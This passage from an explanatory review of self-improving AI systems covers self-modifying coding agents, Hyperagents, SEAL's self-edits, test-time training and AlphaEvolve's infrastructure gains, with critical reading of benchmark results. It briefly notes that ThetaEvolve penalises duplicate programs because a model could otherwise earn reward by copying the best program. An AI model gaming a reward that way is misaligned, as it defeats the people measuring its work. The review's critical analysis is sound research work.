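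The Huxley-Gödel Machine also allocates its tests differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives every working child a batch of tasks straight away, even if the child fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one task at a time, then either tests an existing agent again or creates a new one. It creates a new one whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. 800 tests therefore produce about 55 agents.

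The program chooses agents by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a probability distribution around the agent's success rate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide when there are few results, so an agent with little evidence against it is still picked occasionally. The program uses the clade's success rate to choose a parent and the agent's own success rate to choose which agent to test.

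Wang and colleagues connect this approach to the original Gödel machine with a theorem. It assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget, and that each self-modification uses one unit of it. Under these assumptions, knowing the true value of each clade, meaning the expected score of the best agent it will eventually contain, is enough to make the choices a Gödel machine would make. The actual system doesn't know this value and uses an average of past results instead, so the theorem supports trying to estimate clade value but does not guarantee that the search works well.

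The three self-modifying agents then competed from the same start, with up to 800 tests each.

| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

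The Huxley-Gödel Machine saves a lot of computing time, partly because it keeps every processor busy instead of waiting for a batch to finish. Its accuracy is only slightly higher. On SWE-bench, the difference between 56.7% and 53.3% is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

In a larger run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, an agent using GPT-5 mini improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. The search used these same tasks, so scores on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, are more informative. On the Lite tasks that don't appear in SWE-bench Verified, the evolved agent scored 40.1% and its ancestor 34.8%. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by human engineers, scored 39.6% with the same model. Wang and colleagues call their agent's performance human-level, which is fair as a comparison with SWE-agent on this benchmark.

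### Learning from more than one failure

The Darwin and Huxley versions both base each edit on a single failed task, although the archive contains many other results. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison to the Huxley-Gödel Machine. One shows the editor the same agent's work on two tasks, and the other shows it how agents from two lineages handled the same task.

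Comparing failures narrows down the possible causes. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on five features of its scaffold, any of which could have caused the failure. If it also fails a second task that shares only two of those features, and one defect explains both failures, the defect must be in one of those two. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely in a simplified model where every feature is either right or wrong.

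Both systems used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and were allowed 200 tests and 24 edits. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley version 77.9% and the Mendel version 93.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding scores were 68.3%, 73.3% and 78.3%. The agents evolved on Polyglot were then tested on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, without further changes. The Huxley agent scored 13.3%, slightly below the starting agent's 16.7%, while the Mendel agent scored 26.7%.

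The gains on Polyglot are too large to dismiss, but the exact ranking is uncertain. Without the comparison between lineages, the Mendel version still compares an agent's work on two tasks, yet it scored 74.6%, less than the Huxley version, which makes neither comparison. Comparing work on two tasks is unlikely to do harm, so differences of a few points between runs are probably due to chance. Liu and colleagues say that cost limited how many independent runs they could do.

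### Letting the agent edit the improvement procedure

In all these systems, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures and proposing changes. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the system edit these instructions too, so that it could improve at tasks beyond coding.

A hyperagent is one Python program with two parts. The task agent does the scored work, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. Both start out very simple. The task agent sends its input to a language model once and returns the reply. The meta agent receives the locations of the code and earlier test results, along with the number of rounds left, and may change anything in the program. No separate model like o1 proposes what to improve. The archive and the choice of parents work much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

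On Polyglot, the new design did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The new design therefore had no advantage in the domain for which people had already written good instructions.

Zhang and colleagues then had each system work on two other kinds of task in the same run. In paper review, the agent reads a paper submitted to a machine learning conference and predicts whether the conference accepted it. In robotics, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores movement, and a simulated four-legged robot learns to raise its score through reinforcement learning. During the search, the agent had to make the robot walk forward, but in the final test it had to write a reward function that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

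The table gives the median of five runs on the held-out tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, coding instructions | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
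| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions rewritten for each domain | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent's score of 0.0 in paper review is misleading because it resulted from answers in the wrong format, so the first step was to make the output readable. A useful baseline is closer to one half, because there are only two possible answers. According to one hyperagent's notes, one version accepted 94% of papers and was right 52% of the time. Compared with a baseline of about one half, the improvement is about 20 percentage points, which is still substantial for a task on which human reviewers often disagree.

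The evolved agents did more than fix the format. Early paper-reviewing agents just told the model to be rigorous, while later ones used checklists and explicit decision rules. In robotics, the agents built up notes on which variables the simulator accepts and how large each reward should be, which stopped them from writing reward functions that failed to run. In the final test, their functions usually made the robot jump, while those from the Darwin Gödel Machine with rewritten instructions often only made it stand tall.

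The differences between Hyperagents and its two reduced versions are statistically significant in both domains, but its difference from the Darwin Gödel Machine with rewritten instructions is not. At most, this comparison supports the claim that an editable improvement procedure can match one that people adapt by hand for each domain. That would save work, even if it doesn't produce better agents.

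In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) have since used a similar pair of agents to design optimisation algorithms that include a trained neural network. They report that the system started from a naive template and produced algorithms that beat recent human designs on three classes of problem.

### Whether skill at improving carries over

Zhang and colleagues tested whether meta agents had become better at improving other agents, which better task results alone don't prove. They had the meta agents work in a domain that was new to them, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to improve a task agent but could not change itself. The researchers measured the gain in test accuracy, so a meta agent that had learned only about papers and robots should have had little advantage.

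The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0, as did agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, even after runs in which people had adapted its instructions. Hyperagents from the earlier runs on papers and robots achieved a gain of 0.630.

Transferring a hyperagent moves both its parts, so Zhang and colleagues also transferred each part alone. The meta agent, which writes the modifications, produced a gain of 0.620, while the task agent produced only 0.100, so the skill was almost entirely in the meta agent. They attribute this skill to practices that would help in any domain. Some hyperagents had written code to record scores across rounds and check whether they were rising. Others kept notes on which versions had done best, why a change had backfired, and what to try next.

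This is the clearest evidence from any of these systems that a program can improve its own ability to improve. But the 0.630 gain includes both fixing the answer format and grading better, because the unmodified task agent again scored 0.0 for answers in the wrong format. The original meta agent usually failed to fix even the format in 50 rounds, while the transferred meta agents fixed it and went on to reach useful accuracy.

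The advantage was much smaller in a longer run. After 200 rounds in which meta agents could change themselves, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and new ones reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference is not statistically significant. The learned skills gave the transferred agents an early lead, but the new agents nearly caught up. If improvement were accelerating, that lead would probably grow. Such growth can be hard to see near the top of a scale, because the last errors are the hardest to remove. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

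They also started a transferred meta agent from ProofAutoGrader, the best existing grader. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full grading benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. The gain is small, but ProofAutoGrader was already a competent human design that produced readable answers.

### How much depends on the underlying model

Most of these experiments start from a scaffold that limits the model's performance. With the minimal, one-tool scaffold that Vals AI uses, GPT-5 mini solves 60.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's starting agent solved 53.2% with the same model, and a search using 8,000 tests raised this to 61.4%. The test conditions differ, but the agent the search produced seems to perform about as well as the Vals AI scaffold.

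Elaborate scaffolds built by professional engineers don't always help on this benchmark either. Vals AI found that GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the plain scaffold and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, although Codex cost about half as much per task. Changing the model made a much larger difference, with scores in the plain scaffold ranging from 7.8% to 97.0%.

Scaffolds still matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's jump from 19.0% to 59.5% in the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved agent came entirely from the scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, models also did significantly better on Epoch AI's own version of the test after a February 2026 upgrade, which changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together. A bad scaffold can waste most of a model's ability, but a good one seems to add much less once the model can use a command line well. Gains from a poor starting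 scaffold are therefore weak evidence of how far a system could improve one that people have already refined.

The quality of the edits also depends on the model that writes them, and in several experiments that model was stronger than the one running the agent under test. In the Polyglot run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on an agent that ran on o3-mini. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to write edits for agents that ran on GPT-5 mini in their SWE-bench comparison. The evolved scaffold may contain knowledge that the smaller model could not have supplied, so the result looks more like a strong model helping a weak one than self-improvement. Liu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen avoid this problem because one small model ran the whole process.

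*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tested the editing skill more directly by asking AI agents to build other agents for mathematics, science and programming tasks. Only 5 of 39 combinations of agent and task beat the average of the human-built baseline, and four of those five used Claude models.

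## Experiments with language models that update their own weights

The agents described so far run on frozen models, so they have to store what they learn in the scaffold as code or notes. A model can also learn from text in its prompt, but it loses that knowledge before the next conversation, as MIT News explains. Fine-tuning stores the knowledge in the weights, but a single passage is usually too little text to learn from. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, which addresses this problem by having the model write its own training text, called self-edits. SEAL also trains the model to write better self-edits.

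### How SEAL updates a model

Suppose a passage says that the Corrin Bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry that had run since 1840. SEAL prompts the model to list implications of the passage, and the model might write:

- The ferry at Corrin ran for 92 years.
- Before 1932, people crossed the river at Corrin by ferry.
- The Corrin Bridge was not open in 1900.

Fine-tuning on these lines and the original passage shifts the weights so that the model assigns each line a higher probability. A test program then gives the updated model a question without the passage: how did people cross the river at Corrin in 1900? The passage doesn't mention 1900, but the second implication comes close to answering the question. A model trained on that implication should therefore be more likely to answer "by ferry" than one trained on the passage alone.

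This is SEAL's inner loop. In symbols, the model with weights *θ* reads a context *C*, here the passage, and writes a self-edit SE. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then gives new weights:

*θ*′ = SFT(*θ*, SE)

SEAL runs this loop thousands of times, so each update has to be cheap. It uses low-rank adapters, often called LoRA. A single weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. An adapter leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

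*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, and *α* is a constant that scales the change. With *r* = 32, a typical setting in SEAL, training adjusts 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many as *W* contains. This limits how training can change *W*, but it saves a lot of memory. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, and adding *BA* to *W* makes the change permanent.

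### How SEAL learns to write better self-edits

The outer loop uses reinforcement learning. Each training task pairs a context *C* with a test *τ*, such as a set of questions about a passage. The aim is to maximise

*J*(*θ*) = *E*[*r*(SE, *τ*, *θ*)]

where *E* is the average over the tasks and over the self-edits that the model would write for them. In the basic version, the reward *r* is 1 if the updated model does better on *τ* than the model did before the update, and 0 otherwise.

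Ordinary training would calculate how a slight change in each weight affects *J*. The weights affect *J* in two ways, because they determine both how likely the model is to write each self-edit and where the fine-tuning starts. The first effect is easy to calculate. The second runs through an entire fine-tuning run, a written answer and a grader's yes or no, and a yes-or-no result doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Zweiger and colleagues therefore treat the reward as a fixed number and use only the first effect. For *N* contexts with *M* self-edits each, this gives

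∇*J* ≈ (1/*NM*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ ∇ log *p*(SEᵢⱼ | *C*ᵢ)

where *p* is the probability that the model writes that self-edit and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. Self-edits with a reward of 0 drop out of the sum. What remains is ordinary fine-tuning on the self-edits that worked, so SEAL can simply write several, test them all, discard the failures and train on the rest. This filtering method has the name ReST^EM. Zweiger and colleagues chose it after finding two more elaborate reinforcement learning methods unstable.

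A self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one, so SEAL needs new self-edits every round. It discards the temporary weights *θ*′ after each test. The outer loop therefore trains the model to write useful self-edits rather than to remember the training passages.

### Learning facts from passages

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers tested every self-edit three times and trained the model on the best one for each passage. They then evaluated the model on 974 questions about 200 other passages. In one test, the model learned each passage separately, starting afresh each time. In the other, it learned all 200 in one training run. The table shows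 the percentage of questions it answered correctly without seeing the passages.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing, so the rewritten text accounts for nearly all of the gain. Training on SEAL's text also worked slightly better than training on text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. For single passages, the difference is 0.7 percentage points, or about seven questions, which could easily be chance. The 4.4-point difference for 200 passages is more convincing. But the outer loop had trained the small model specifically to write text it could learn from, and GPT-4.1 had no training for this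 task.

Changing the prompt helped as much as reinforcement learning did. Zweiger and colleagues tried five prompts in the single-passage setting:

| Prompt | Before reinforcement learning | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4 | 55.6 |
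| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

Asking for a "long" list raised accuracy by 9.6 points without reinforcement learning, more than the 7.3 points gained from two rounds of reinforcement learning with the original prompt. Reinforcement learning also made the self-edits longer, at least in the example Zweiger and colleagues show, so part of its benefit may come from the extra text. Length can't explain the whole benefit, because reinforcement learning raised accuracy with every prompt, including the one that already asked for a very long list. The gain was smallest with the "long" prompt, at 2.5 points.

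SEAL's text overtook GPT-4.1's after two rounds, and further rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. This is self-improvement, and the outer loop improves the skill that produces the weight updates. But the experiment doesn't test whether learning from passages makes the model better at writing its next self-edit, so it isn't evidence of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

### Choosing training settings for puzzles

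The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Here the self-edit is a short list of settings rather than text to learn from. The model decides whether to create extra examples by methods such as rotating and resizing the grids, how fast to train, how many times to go through the examples, and whether to learn from all the text or only the answers. Existing code then builds the examples and fine-tunes the model on them.

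Zweiger and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with no special training on ARC. They trained it on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each, and tested it on 8 others, with 5 for each. Of the 40 self-edits in the test, 72.5% led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. The model solved none of the puzzles from the examples in its prompt alone.

These percentages are weak evidence of performance on ARC as a whole, because the researchers selected puzzles that the small model could solve with good training settings. A single set of settings designed by people solved all eight puzzles, so SEAL only had to learn which settings usually work, and it still did worse than the human design. But the result shows that a model can learn to make such choices from feedback, and the increase from 8 successes out of 40 to 29 is large.

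### What people decided, and what it cost

In both experiments, people chose the tasks, wrote the reward rule and supplied the code for the two loops. In the passage experiment, the questions and correct answers came with the dataset, and GPT-4.1 graded the model's answers. The researchers wrote the prompt and chose the training settings by trying many combinations, so the model decided only what to write. In the ARC experiment, the model had more control over training but less over the text, since it could only choose from a list of options.

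SEAL needs prepared questions, which limits where it can work because most text does not come with them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own questions while it can still see the passage. The model's evaluation would then depend partly on the model itself.

Testing one self-edit takes about 30 to 45 seconds, because SEAL has to fine-tune a model and run it on the questions. Many other kinds of reinforcement learning only have to compare an answer with the correct one or run a scoring model once. One round on 50 passages required 750 such tests and took about six hours on two H100 AI chips. That is practical for a model with 7 billion weights, but a much larger one would need far more computation.

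In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-8B, rather than people, write the instructions for producing its training text and choose the main training settings. With an archive of earlier instructions and their scores, the model's best version reached 45.1% on 200 SQuAD passages, while the human-written "rewrite" prompt started at 50.3%.

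The archive began with the two best and two worst of SEAL's human-written prompts, and nothing the model wrote displaced the top two. By the last round, the model's instructions were nearly identical to one another and mostly combined ideas from those two prompts. In the first round, the model set the learning rate so high that accuracy fell to 4.4%. The archive helped it recover, since the next prompts listed some of those failures among the worst results.

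Accuracy with the "rewrite" prompt also fell, from 50.3% to 40.7% over four rounds, whereas it had risen in SEAL. Cheong and colleagues used a different model and left the original passage out of the training text, among other changes, so the cause is uncertain. Including the passage may help keep the model from drifting away from the facts as it learns from its own writing.

### Forgetting earlier updates

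Neural networks often lose what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights help store many facts, so an update that adds one fact can disturb others. When Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of eight self-edits to one model, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse.

Results are much worse over longer series of updates. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) updated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 SQuAD passages, one after another. They compared SEAL's updates with their own system, SCoL, in which the model chooses up to 10 of its 28 layers to update for each passage. SCoL's reward is the accuracy on the new passage minus the average fall in accuracy on earlier ones.

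| Method | Accuracy just after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's updates | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always update the last 10 layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

SCoL retained far more than SEAL, and the penalty for forgetting clearly helped. But always updating the last ten layers retained almost as much, so letting the model choose which layers to update mainly helped it learn new passages. More importantly, after a sequence of updates, every method, including SCoL, which was designed to prevent forgetting, left the model less accurate on the earlier passages than if it had never studied them.

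SCoL did better on long documents. The researchers divided each document into segments, updated the model on one segment at a time, and asked a question at the end. On 40 documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), accuracy was 42.3%, compared with 38.0% when the model had the whole document in its prompt. On 20 documents twice as long, accuracy was 37.0%, compared with 35.5%. The second difference is too small to mean much with 20 documents, and training on the whole document at once reached 41.5%.

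The kind of text in later updates also affects how much a model forgets. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked the model some questions that only required recalling the fact and others that required using it, such as whether a zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

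After the twentieth update, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about earlier facts when the training text just repeated each fact, but 46% when the text contained 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. This supports SEAL's approach of rewriting passages, although in this experiment another model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the examples.

O'Neill and colleagues then separately varied the text for one fact and the text for the ten facts that followed it. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the first fact itself made no clear difference.

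Even when the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, it typically still assigned the original statement a higher probability than it had before training. The median fact kept 69% of the increase in log-probability from training. Some forgetting may therefore be a failure to retrieve facts rather than a loss of them. If so, better training could recover part of the knowledge. But a separate method, which kept the adapters for different facts from overlapping, made little difference to accuracy.

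Another approach is to check each update before keeping it. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that accepts, shrinks or rejects a self-edit depending on how much it would disturb earlier knowledge. A stricter gate reduces forgetting, but one that is too strict prevents the model from learning. A model can instead store facts in a searchable file, where adding an entry doesn't alter the others. Updating the weights makes more sense for skills that are hard to write down.

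### Training the model during a program search

AlphaEvolve's language models are frozen, so they can't learn to write better programs during a search. Test-time training removes this limit by updating the model's weights while it works on the problem, using the evaluator's scores as rewards. EvoTune, which Surina and colleagues presented in 2025, was among the first systems to train the model that writes the candidate programs.

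*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) simplifies OpenEvolve and adds reinforcement learning. At each step, the system selects 32 programs from a database of up to 10,000 and prompts the model for 16 edits of each, which gives the model 512 new programs to learn from. The system penalises any program identical to an earlier one, since the model could otherwise earn a good reward by copying the best program so far.

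The table compares runs with and without training after the same number of steps. Each score is the average of the best results from three runs.

| Problem | Model size (weights) | Frozen model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 1.5 billion | 2.0265 | 2.3498 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 8 billion | 2.63542 | 2.63598 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5 billion | 1.6831 | 1.6412 |
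| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 8 billion | 1.5498 | 1.5210 |
| Matrix with a large determinant (higher is better) | 1.5 billion | 0.3264 | 0.4808 |
| Matrix with a large determinant (higher is better) | 8 billion | 0.5500 | 0.5696 |

Training helped in every comparison, though a step with training uses more computing than one without. Frozen models usually didn't catch up with the trained ones when given more steps. The exception was on the matrix problem, where the smaller frozen model averaged 0.4920 with three times as many steps.

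ThetaEvolve also set records on two problems with the 8-billion-weight model, but these are weaker evidence that training helps. On circle packing, the model with frozen weights also beat AlphaEvolve's original result. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the search started from AlphaEvolve's solution and lowered its bound only from 1.503164 to 1.503133.

To test whether the 1.5-billion-weight model had learned something general about improving programs, the researchers took it after 150 steps of training on circle packing, froze its weights, and used it to search for solutions to other problems. On average it did better than the original model, and it often did as well as a model trained on the new problem. Rewarding the model only for producing edits in the right format gave no improvement.

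This resembles the transfer test in Hyperagents, except that the skill is stored in the weights rather than the scaffold. It is good evidence that training can improve the part of a system that proposes changes. But the model was very small and initially poor at the task, and nobody tested whether its new skill made further training more productive.

### Training for a single answer

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, take the idea further with TTT-Discover, which trains a model on one problem to find one excellent solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this because it maximises the average score. For example, a version of a model that scores 1 on each of four attempts has a higher average than one that scores 0, 0, 0 and 3, even though the second version found the better solution.

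TTT-Discover instead maximises

log *E*[*e*^(*βR*)]

where *R* is the score of an attempt and *β* determines how strongly the formula favors high scores. With *β* = 2, the steady version gets 2.0 and the erratic one 4.6, so training now prefers the erratic one. A very large *β* would count practically nothing but the best attempt and make training unstable, so the system adjusts it during the run. It also chooses which earlier solutions to build on by the best result that has come from each, with a bonus for solutions it has rarely tried.

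A run trains gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps with 512 attempts each, and costs about $500. For comparison, the researchers gave the frozen model the same total of 25,600 attempts, each independent of the others.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve's best | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
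| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover beat independent attempts on all three problems and AlphaEvolve on two. But on the Erdős problem, the frozen model also beat AlphaEvolve without evolution or training. This fits Gideoni and colleagues' finding that simple methods can do well on such problems.

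Training made a much bigger difference in a competition to write a fast GPU kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a graphics chip. The kernel had to perform TriMul, a calculation used to predict protein structures. On an H100 chip, the best kernel from independent attempts took 5,390 microseconds, the best human entry took 1,371, and TTT-Discover's took 1,161. TTT-Discover's kernel was also faster than the human entries on three other types of chip, although its speed was measured only on the H100 during training.

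The competition's organisers wrote that TTT-Discover's kernel used a similar strategy to the best human entry but executed it better. They also warned that its less precise numbers, which the rules allowed, could cause errors in full-scale use. In another kernel competition, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry.

Some of these gains may be possible without changing the weights of the model that writes the programs. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests strategies, while a stronger frozen model turns them into code. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep all the weights fixed and have the system write down lessons from its attempts to use in later prompts. On the problems they tried, using TTT-Discover's framework with Qwen3-8B, they found that this memory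 was an effective and cheaper alternative to training.

### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combines weight updates with the scaffold changes of the earlier coding agents. A frozen model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the full record of an agent's work and chooses whether to rewrite the agent's scaffold or train its weights. For training, it also chooses the reinforcement learning method. The agent runs on gpt-oss-120b. In the three experiments, SIA began with scaffold changes and switched to training when progress stalled.

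| Task | Start | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weights | Earlier best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Writing a TriMul kernel (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Removing noise from genetic data (score, higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

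These results don't establish Hebbar and colleagues' conclusion that weight updates give the model knowledge that no scaffold or prompt could. The combined version continued after the scaffold-only version had stopped, so it received extra computing as well as a second kind of change. The experiment also had no version that changed only the weights.

TTT-Discover partly fills this gap for the kernel task. It used the same language model, changed only the weights, and reached 1,161 microseconds, so most of SIA's gain on this task may have come from training. SIA's scaffold-only version was also a weak comparison. Its kernel took more than twice as long as the 5,390 microseconds TTT-Discover reports for independent attempts by the same model with its weights frozen.

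A more serious problem is that the 70.1% accuracy on the legal task doesn't come from a held-out test. SIA scored the model's programs on the same test cases during training. It is also unclear how much law the model learned, since its task was to write a program that classified the cases, and the scaffold already used a conventional statistical classifier.

In the genetic task, weight training led the model to add two lines of code that rounded its estimates to whole numbers and removed negative ones. This correction was sensible because the data are counts, but a scaffold edit could have made it just as well. SIA shows that one system can manage both kinds of change, and that training can restart progress after scaffold edits stall. The part of the system that decides what to change doesn't improve, and Hebbar and colleagues propose training it in future work.

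### Models that create their own practice material

People choose the passages SEAL learns from and the problems used in test-time training, but a model can also produce its own practice material. Yang found that a model given a fixed collection of human text could write additional text that improved its basic training, without copying from a stronger model. According to the ThetaEvolve paper, when AlphaProof is given a hard theorem, it creates variants of the theorem and trains on them before returning to the original. These variants form a curriculum, a series of practice problems suited to what the model needs to learn.

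Lean checks every proof that AlphaProof writes, so the model can't be rewarded for an incorrect one. Other methods have no such check. Some let the model judge its own answers, while others have it answer a question many times and treat the most common answer as correct.

Majority voting works when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote rewards the wrong answer, and training makes it more common. So even with a curriculum that supplies unlimited practice, the model needs a reliable way to tell whether its answers are right. Zweiger and colleagues argue that such methods are limited by how well the model can already evaluate answers, and prefer learning from outside data.

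## Observed effects on the making of AI systems

Most experiments so far have used benchmarks and mathematical problems. AI companies also use AI to build the software, chips and models that later systems depend on, where the effects occur at full scale. But these companies rarely do part of their work without AI for comparison, and they decide what to publish. The evidence is strongest for single pieces of software, whose speed engineers can measure, and weaker for claims about a whole company's research.

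### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google's Borg software assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle, so the idle capacity is stranded. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that ranks the machines available for a job. If the job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

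−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favors machines where the job would use both resources evenly.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free scores −3. One with 8 processors and 160 GB free scores −5.8, because the job would leave it with 4 processors and 144 GB, and the processors would probably run out long before the memory.

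Novikov and colleagues scored candidate scheduling rules in a simulator that used records of past jobs, then tested the best one on recent records that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, and Google introduced it on all its machines. Later measurements matched the simulator's results. On average, the new rule recovers 0.7% of Google's total computing capacity, which would otherwise be stranded. Because no machines still used the old rule, the simulator is the closest thing to a control group. The gain isn't specific to AI, because Borg, Google's job scheduler, handles the company's other work too.

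The new rule carries little risk because it only ranks machines that have already passed Borg's suitability checks. Engineers can also read it, which is one reason Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

### How a 23% faster kernel saved 1% of training time

Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices. The kernel that does this on Google's AI chips (TPUs) divides each multiplication into smaller blocks, or tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip, and experts had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring candidates by the kernel's running time on real TPUs. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, used half in the search, and kept the other half for testing.

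AlphaEvolve found a new rule for splitting large matrix multiplications into smaller ones in a kernel used to train Gemini. The rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, whereas engineers usually spend months on such work.

The two percentages show how much of the training time the kernel had taken. If it took a share *f* and now runs 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

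*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.187*f*

For this to equal 1%, *f* must be about 5.3%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true share could be between about 3% and 8%. Even if the kernel had taken no time at all, training would have been only about 5% shorter. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. It would take 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time.

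In 2025 Novikov and colleagues called the gains from AlphaEvolve's work on its own infrastructure and models "moderate", and wrote that the feedback loops for improving its next version were "on the order of months". "Moderate" seems right, because a 1% saving allows only about 1% more training, which would hardly change what the next Gemini can do.

### Attention, chips and later uses

AlphaEvolve also edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, which is how a language model relates different parts of a text. The edits made the FlashAttention code 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. During the search, each edited version had to match the original's results on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The result applies to one configuration of a model that was already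 in use, so it sped up running the model, not training it.

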